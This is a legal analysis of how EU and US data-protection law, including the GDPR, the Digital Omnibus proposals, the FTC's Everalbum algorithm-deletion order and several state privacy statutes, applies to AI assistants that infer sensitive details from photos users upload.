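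These rulings do not answer much of the original criticism. The credit cases help people who have been refused a contract, but a chatbot that infers the illness of a user's friend makes no decision about her. Inferences outside the special categories, such as an address, an income or a daily routine, get only ordinary protection, even though an address can be the most dangerous fact that a picture reveals.

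Another reply is that the GDPR already requires fairness, accuracy and relevance, and that regulators need to enforce these duties more than they need a new right. This is persuasive for a company that builds profiles, because an inspector can examine them. It is less persuasive for a chatbot, whose inference may exist only while it writes an answer. The proposed right would face the same difficulty. A general-purpose model draws so many unplanned inferences that its provider could not justify each one in advance. At most, the provider could justify rules about which kinds of conclusion the chatbot may state or remember.

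### Recent decisions about images

In *Russmedia*, decided by the CJEU in December 2025, someone had placed an advert on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photos and telephone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the marketplace was a controller and could not rely on the usual immunity of hosting services. Before publishing, it had to identify adverts containing sensitive data and check whether the advertiser was the person concerned. If not, it had to refuse the advert unless that person had explicitly consented or another exception applied.

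If courts extended this to chatbots, a provider might have to look for sensitive details in uploads before using them. Oddly, it would then need to analyse the insulin box to avoid processing information about it. The comparison is imperfect because the marketplace showed the woman's photos to anyone on the internet, while a chatbot returns its answer to one user.

Regulators have concentrated on how companies obtain images. The Italian fine against Meta concerned consent to access phone galleries, and the EDPB's statement on smart glasses dealt mainly with recording people without their knowledge. Neither establishes what an assistant may infer from objects in a photo that a user chose to upload. Privacy International sees gaps in accountability for models that geolocate photos and calls for harmonised approaches to assessing and reducing the risks.

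### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The AI Act amendments went ahead separately and are now law, but the GDPR amendments have not been adopted, so the rules described above still apply. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, after which the institutions will negotiate a final text.

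| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged, with new rules on pseudonymised data |
| Sensitive data in AI | Allowed if the company does not seek them and takes safeguards | Allowed for training, with safeguards |
| Legal basis for AI | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests, with a right to object |

The narrower definition of personal data would have mattered most for photos. Under the Commission's proposal, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. The GDPR might then not have applied to a provider's use of a photo of a living room if the provider could not work out whose room it was, even if the user or a neighbour would recognise it. Europe's data protection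 authorities objected, and the member states removed the change from their draft early in 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The exception for sensitive data is meant for situations like the insulin box. According to a Council of the EU paper, the Commission wanted it to apply only where a company does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains "residually" in the development or operation of an AI system. Under the Commission's text, the company would first have to try to avoid such data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, it would have to keep the data out of the system's answers. The chatbot could then lawfully receive the photo, provided it did not discuss the friend's diabetes.

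That would resolve much of the uncertainty left by C-252/21, and arguably sensibly, because it regulates the inference rather than the mere presence of an object. It would also give companies a reason not to look closely for sensitive data, since their duty to remove it starts when they find it. The final wording will matter for chatbots, because White describes the Council's version as allowing sensitive data in model training, whereas answering a question about an uploaded photo is part of operating a model.

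The legal basis is the most disputed point. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the campaign group that Schrems founded, describes the Council's text as a "digital expropriation". In its reading, companies would automatically have an overriding legitimate interest whenever they use personal data in the context of AI, including data about people who have never been their customers. Rudl, more cautiously, writes that Article 6 of the GDPR would remain the legal basis and that people could still object. Much depends on whether regulators could still find that a person's interests outweigh the company's. In either case, a right to object would do little for the friend, because she would first have to discover that the photo exists.

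The accounts also differ on whether Germany supported the text. noyb counts Germany among the text's supporters, while Rudl reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia, partly because Germany wanted the Commission to assess the effects first.

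## The Everalbum order and data minimisation law in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. The main federal rule for photos is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and in 2021 ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models built from its customers' pictures. Some states have stricter rules, but a bill in Congress would override many of them.

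### From photo album to training data

Everalbum, a Californian company, launched the photo-storage app Ever in 2015, and about 12 million people installed it. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, in February 2017 the company added a feature called Friends, which grouped pictures by the faces in them. Everalbum switched on face recognition for all users of the mobile app and gave them no way to turn it off.

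Between September 2017 and August 2019, the company also extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public collections to make four training sets. Its software chose sharp, reasonably large faces of people whom users had tagged in enough pictures. Tags such as "Mom", which users added to find photos again, therefore also served as labels for the training data.

Everalbum discarded the technology it developed with the first two sets. For the fourth set, it used only photos from people who had agreed to face recognition in the app. It used the resulting technology in Ever and in Paravision, a business that sold face recognition for purposes such as security and payments. But in the pop-up, Everalbum had asked users only whether Ever should use face recognition to create albums of them and their friends, and had not mentioned developing a commercial product.

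### A case about broken promises

The FTC accused Everalbum of deceiving users in two ways. A help page implied that the app used face recognition only if the user had turned it on, which was untrue for most users until April 2019. Everalbum also told users that deactivating an account would delete their photos. About 36,000 people had deactivated their accounts since January 2017, but the company deleted none of their photos until at least October 2019.

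Neither charge was about the training itself, so the case did not establish that a photo app may use pictures only for storage. A company can also reduce its risk under this rule by promising less. If an AI provider clearly states that it trains on uploads, someone who sends it the kitchen photo will struggle to argue that the provider deceived them.

Section 5 also bans unfair practices, meaning those likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The FTC relied on this rule in its case against Kochava, which sold location data from hundreds of millions of mobile devices. In 2024 a federal court accepted that an invasion of privacy can itself be a harm.

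A settlement in May 2026 banned Kochava from selling data about visits to places such as clinics and churches, unless a customer had consented and requested a service that needed the data. *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, a Yale Journal on Regulation article by three former federal officials, points out that the settlement did not ban Kochava from using the data. A similar order in 2024 had banned such use. Kochava could still infer someone's illness or religion from the places they visit, as long as it didn't sell the underlying location data.

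### Why the FTC required Everalbum to delete its models

The order became final in May 2021. Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. It had 90 days to delete both face embeddings made without users' express consent and any models developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever users. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* defined biometric information to include images of users' faces. It made no exception for models trained only on photos from people who had agreed to face recognition.

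If the FTC had required Everalbum to delete only the photos, the company could have kept most of what it had gained from them, because deleting photos does not undo the changes that training made to a model's parameters. Chopra (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, welcomed the order because it made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception", but regretted that the company paid no penalty. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5.

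Suppose misused photos add $2 million to the value of a $10 million model. A company that has to delete only the photos keeps the $2 million, but one that has to delete the model loses $10 million. Only the threat of losing the model gives a company a strong reason not to misuse photos.

The order may have harmed Everalbum less than this suggests. The company closed Ever in September 2020, before the settlement, and later renamed itself Paravision. In its 2022 compliance report, Paravision stated that it had deleted everything the order required and that the technology it sold had not been trained on Ever data. The FTC could demand records and interview staff, but the order relied mainly on the company's sworn statements.

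### Models with many sources

Everalbum's models had a single function, and users' photos were an important source of training data. A general-purpose assistant learns from a vast number of images and texts. If the order's words "in whole or in part" were applied literally to such an assistant, a company would have to delete the entire model because of one unlawfully obtained photo.

For example, a model might cost $500 million to train, with one in 100,000 of its training items coming from misused photos. If every item contributed equally, those photos would account for $5,000 of the cost. A court might well consider deleting the whole model disproportionate, especially if millions of people relied on it. Deletion would also leave in place any copies that others had downloaded and any smaller models trained on the original's answers.

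A regulator could instead order the company to leave the photos out of its next model. Another option is machine unlearning, which adjusts a model to reduce the influence of particular training items, but it is hard to prove that no influence remains. Both remedies are more proportionate than deleting the model but deter misuse less.

None of these remedies would stop a model from drawing incidental inferences. A replacement trained entirely on lawfully obtained photos could read the prescription in the kitchen photo just as well. Deleting a model protects people whose photos a company misused for training, but not people whose photos the next model analyses.

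### Later orders

According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC first required a company to delete algorithms in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected Facebook users' data. The remedy became more common after Everalbum. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement* describes a 2023 order requiring Ring, Amazon's security camera company, to delete algorithms derived from customers' videos it had unlawfully reviewed. In December 2023 the FTC told the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete photos from its face-recognition system, along with any models built with them.

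More recently the FTC has been reluctant to use the remedy. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which it accused of breaching its own privacy policy by giving an outside company nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other data. The company was Clarifai, a face-recognition business in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The settlement bars OkCupid from misrepresenting how it handles data but requires no payment or deletion.

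On the day of the announcement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained available. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, note that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either.

Clarifai deleted the photos and the models anyway, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. It had received the photos 12 years earlier, so the models had probably lost most of their commercial value.

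### Three state laws and the kitchen photo

The California Consumer Privacy Act requires a company's collection, use and storage of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. Under the state's regulations, this depends on what people would reasonably expect and what harm might follow, such as precise location data revealing visits to healthcare providers.

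Using the kitchen photo to suggest a recipe would easily pass this test, but adding epilepsy to an advertising profile probably would not. Training is harder to judge, because a provider could argue that it had disclosed this purpose and that users now expect it.

In 2025 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, reached a $1.55 million settlement with the health website Healthline, which had sent advertisers article titles that suggested readers had a particular illness. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that lets trackers collect a title such as "Epilepsy medication schedule".

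In a 2022 opinion, California Attorney General Rob Bonta concluded that an inference is personal information if a company draws it from other personal information and uses it to create a profile of someone. People can ask to see such inferences, even those the company generated itself, but the company does not have to reveal its algorithm. If an assistant saved "has epilepsy" in its memory of a user, the user could ask to see it. If the model inferred epilepsy only while writing an answer and the company stored nothing, there would probably be no profile to disclose. The opinion does not bind courts, though they usually give such opinions weight.

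Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act took effect in October 2025 and has applied to companies' processing of data since April 2026. It limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the person has requested. A company therefore can't justify collecting more by listing extra purposes in its privacy policy. Companies may process sensitive data only when it is "strictly necessary" for the requested service, even if the person consents to more. The law also bans selling sensitive data.

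Maryland's definition of health data covers personal data that a company uses to identify someone's health status. A prescription in the background of the kitchen photo may not count until the company uses it for that purpose. Inferring epilepsy from the prescription is strictly necessary if the user asks what their own tablets are for, but not if they want a recipe.

The answer is less clear if the tablets belong to the user's partner. The law refers to a service requested by the person the data is about, and the partner has requested nothing. Read literally, it could stop an assistant from helping someone understand a relative's medicine. Courts may avoid that result, but the wording gives people in the background stronger protection than a rule based on the user's consent would.

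Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. It excludes photographs, but courts have applied it to face templates that software creates from photos. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation was negligent and $5,000 if intentional or reckless. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over a feature that suggested whom to tag in photos.

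If the kitchen photo showed a friend at the table, an assistant that matched her face against a database would probably need her written consent. The law is less likely to cover an ordinary description of the scene. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the numerical face signatures Facebook made of non-users fell outside the law because they could not identify anyone. The embeddings inside a vision-language model might fall outside it for the same reason. The law does not cover the prescription, the school letter or the church tower.

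### Attempts to override state law

On 22 April 2026 Republicans in the House of Representatives introduced the SECURE Data Act, which would create national privacy rights and replace state laws on the same subjects. According to the law firm Finnegan, it might also affect the Illinois biometric law.

The SECURE Data Act would limit data collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for purposes the company has disclosed, and would require consent for processing sensitive data. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *It's time to pass the SECURE Data Act* argues that the minimisation rule matches those in Colorado, Virginia, Connecticut and other states. But Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky, Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026) points out that the rule is narrower than California's. It is also clearly weaker than Maryland's. An AI provider that disclosed "improving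 our models" as a purpose could argue that it needed every ordinary photo to do this.

The Everalbum case shows what people could lose if federal law replaced stricter state laws. In May 2018, Everalbum began letting users in Illinois, Texas and Washington state choose whether to use face recognition, almost a year before it gave most other Americans that choice. It also left their faces out of its third training set. Chopra attributed this extra care to the three states' biometric laws and urged Congress not to override state protections.

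At a hearing in June, supporters of the bill argued that the laws of 22 states confuse businesses and leave people elsewhere unprotected, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Two Republicans questioned how the bill would handle consent. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it by then.

The FTC has also challenged state laws that affect what AI systems tell users. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that a proposed policy statement, released in July 2026, warns companies that they could be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's answers to comply with state AI laws. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) indicates that the FTC is concerned about changes companies don't disclose. A state could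 still limit how long a company stores photos, but if it required assistants to withhold the location of private homes, companies might have to tell users about the restriction.

### Whether minimisation holds back useful products

Alan McQuinn and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposed minimisation requirements in 2019, arguing that organisations often can't predict which data will prove valuable. Their argument applies to image models, since photos of unusual kitchens, medicine boxes and street signs may help a model with tasks its developers have not thought of. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the committee that held the hearing, defended the SECURE Data Act by saying that the United States is competing with China to innovate.

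Fitzgerald (2026), deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued in testimony that a rule based on disclosure gives people no real choice. She asked whether she should tell her son he can't play soccer because she doesn't want an app to train AI on her data. She also quoted Connecticut's Attorney General, who called his state's similar rule an "exploitable standard". EPIC's *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law. The SECURE Data Act Isn't It* adds that such a rule rewards companies for describing their purposes as broadly as possible.

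Everalbum's experience suggests that a company can ask for consent and still improve its models. About 300,000 users answered the pop-up, and only about a quarter turned face recognition off. Everalbum developed the technology it put into its products using the training set limited to people who had agreed.

Paravision later reported that its technology ranked among the best in the world, although the company used only public collections, employees' pictures and purchased images whose suppliers had to obtain consent. This evidence is limited because people in public collections may never have agreed to the use of their images for training, and face recognition needs less varied data than a general assistant.

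The objection is stronger against Maryland's rule for sensitive data. Someone with a rare skin condition might want an assistant to learn from their photos, but under that rule their consent would not be enough. Limits on storing, profiling and training would interfere less with everyday use. The company could still suggest a recipe from the kitchen photo, then delete the picture unless the user separately agreed to its use for training.
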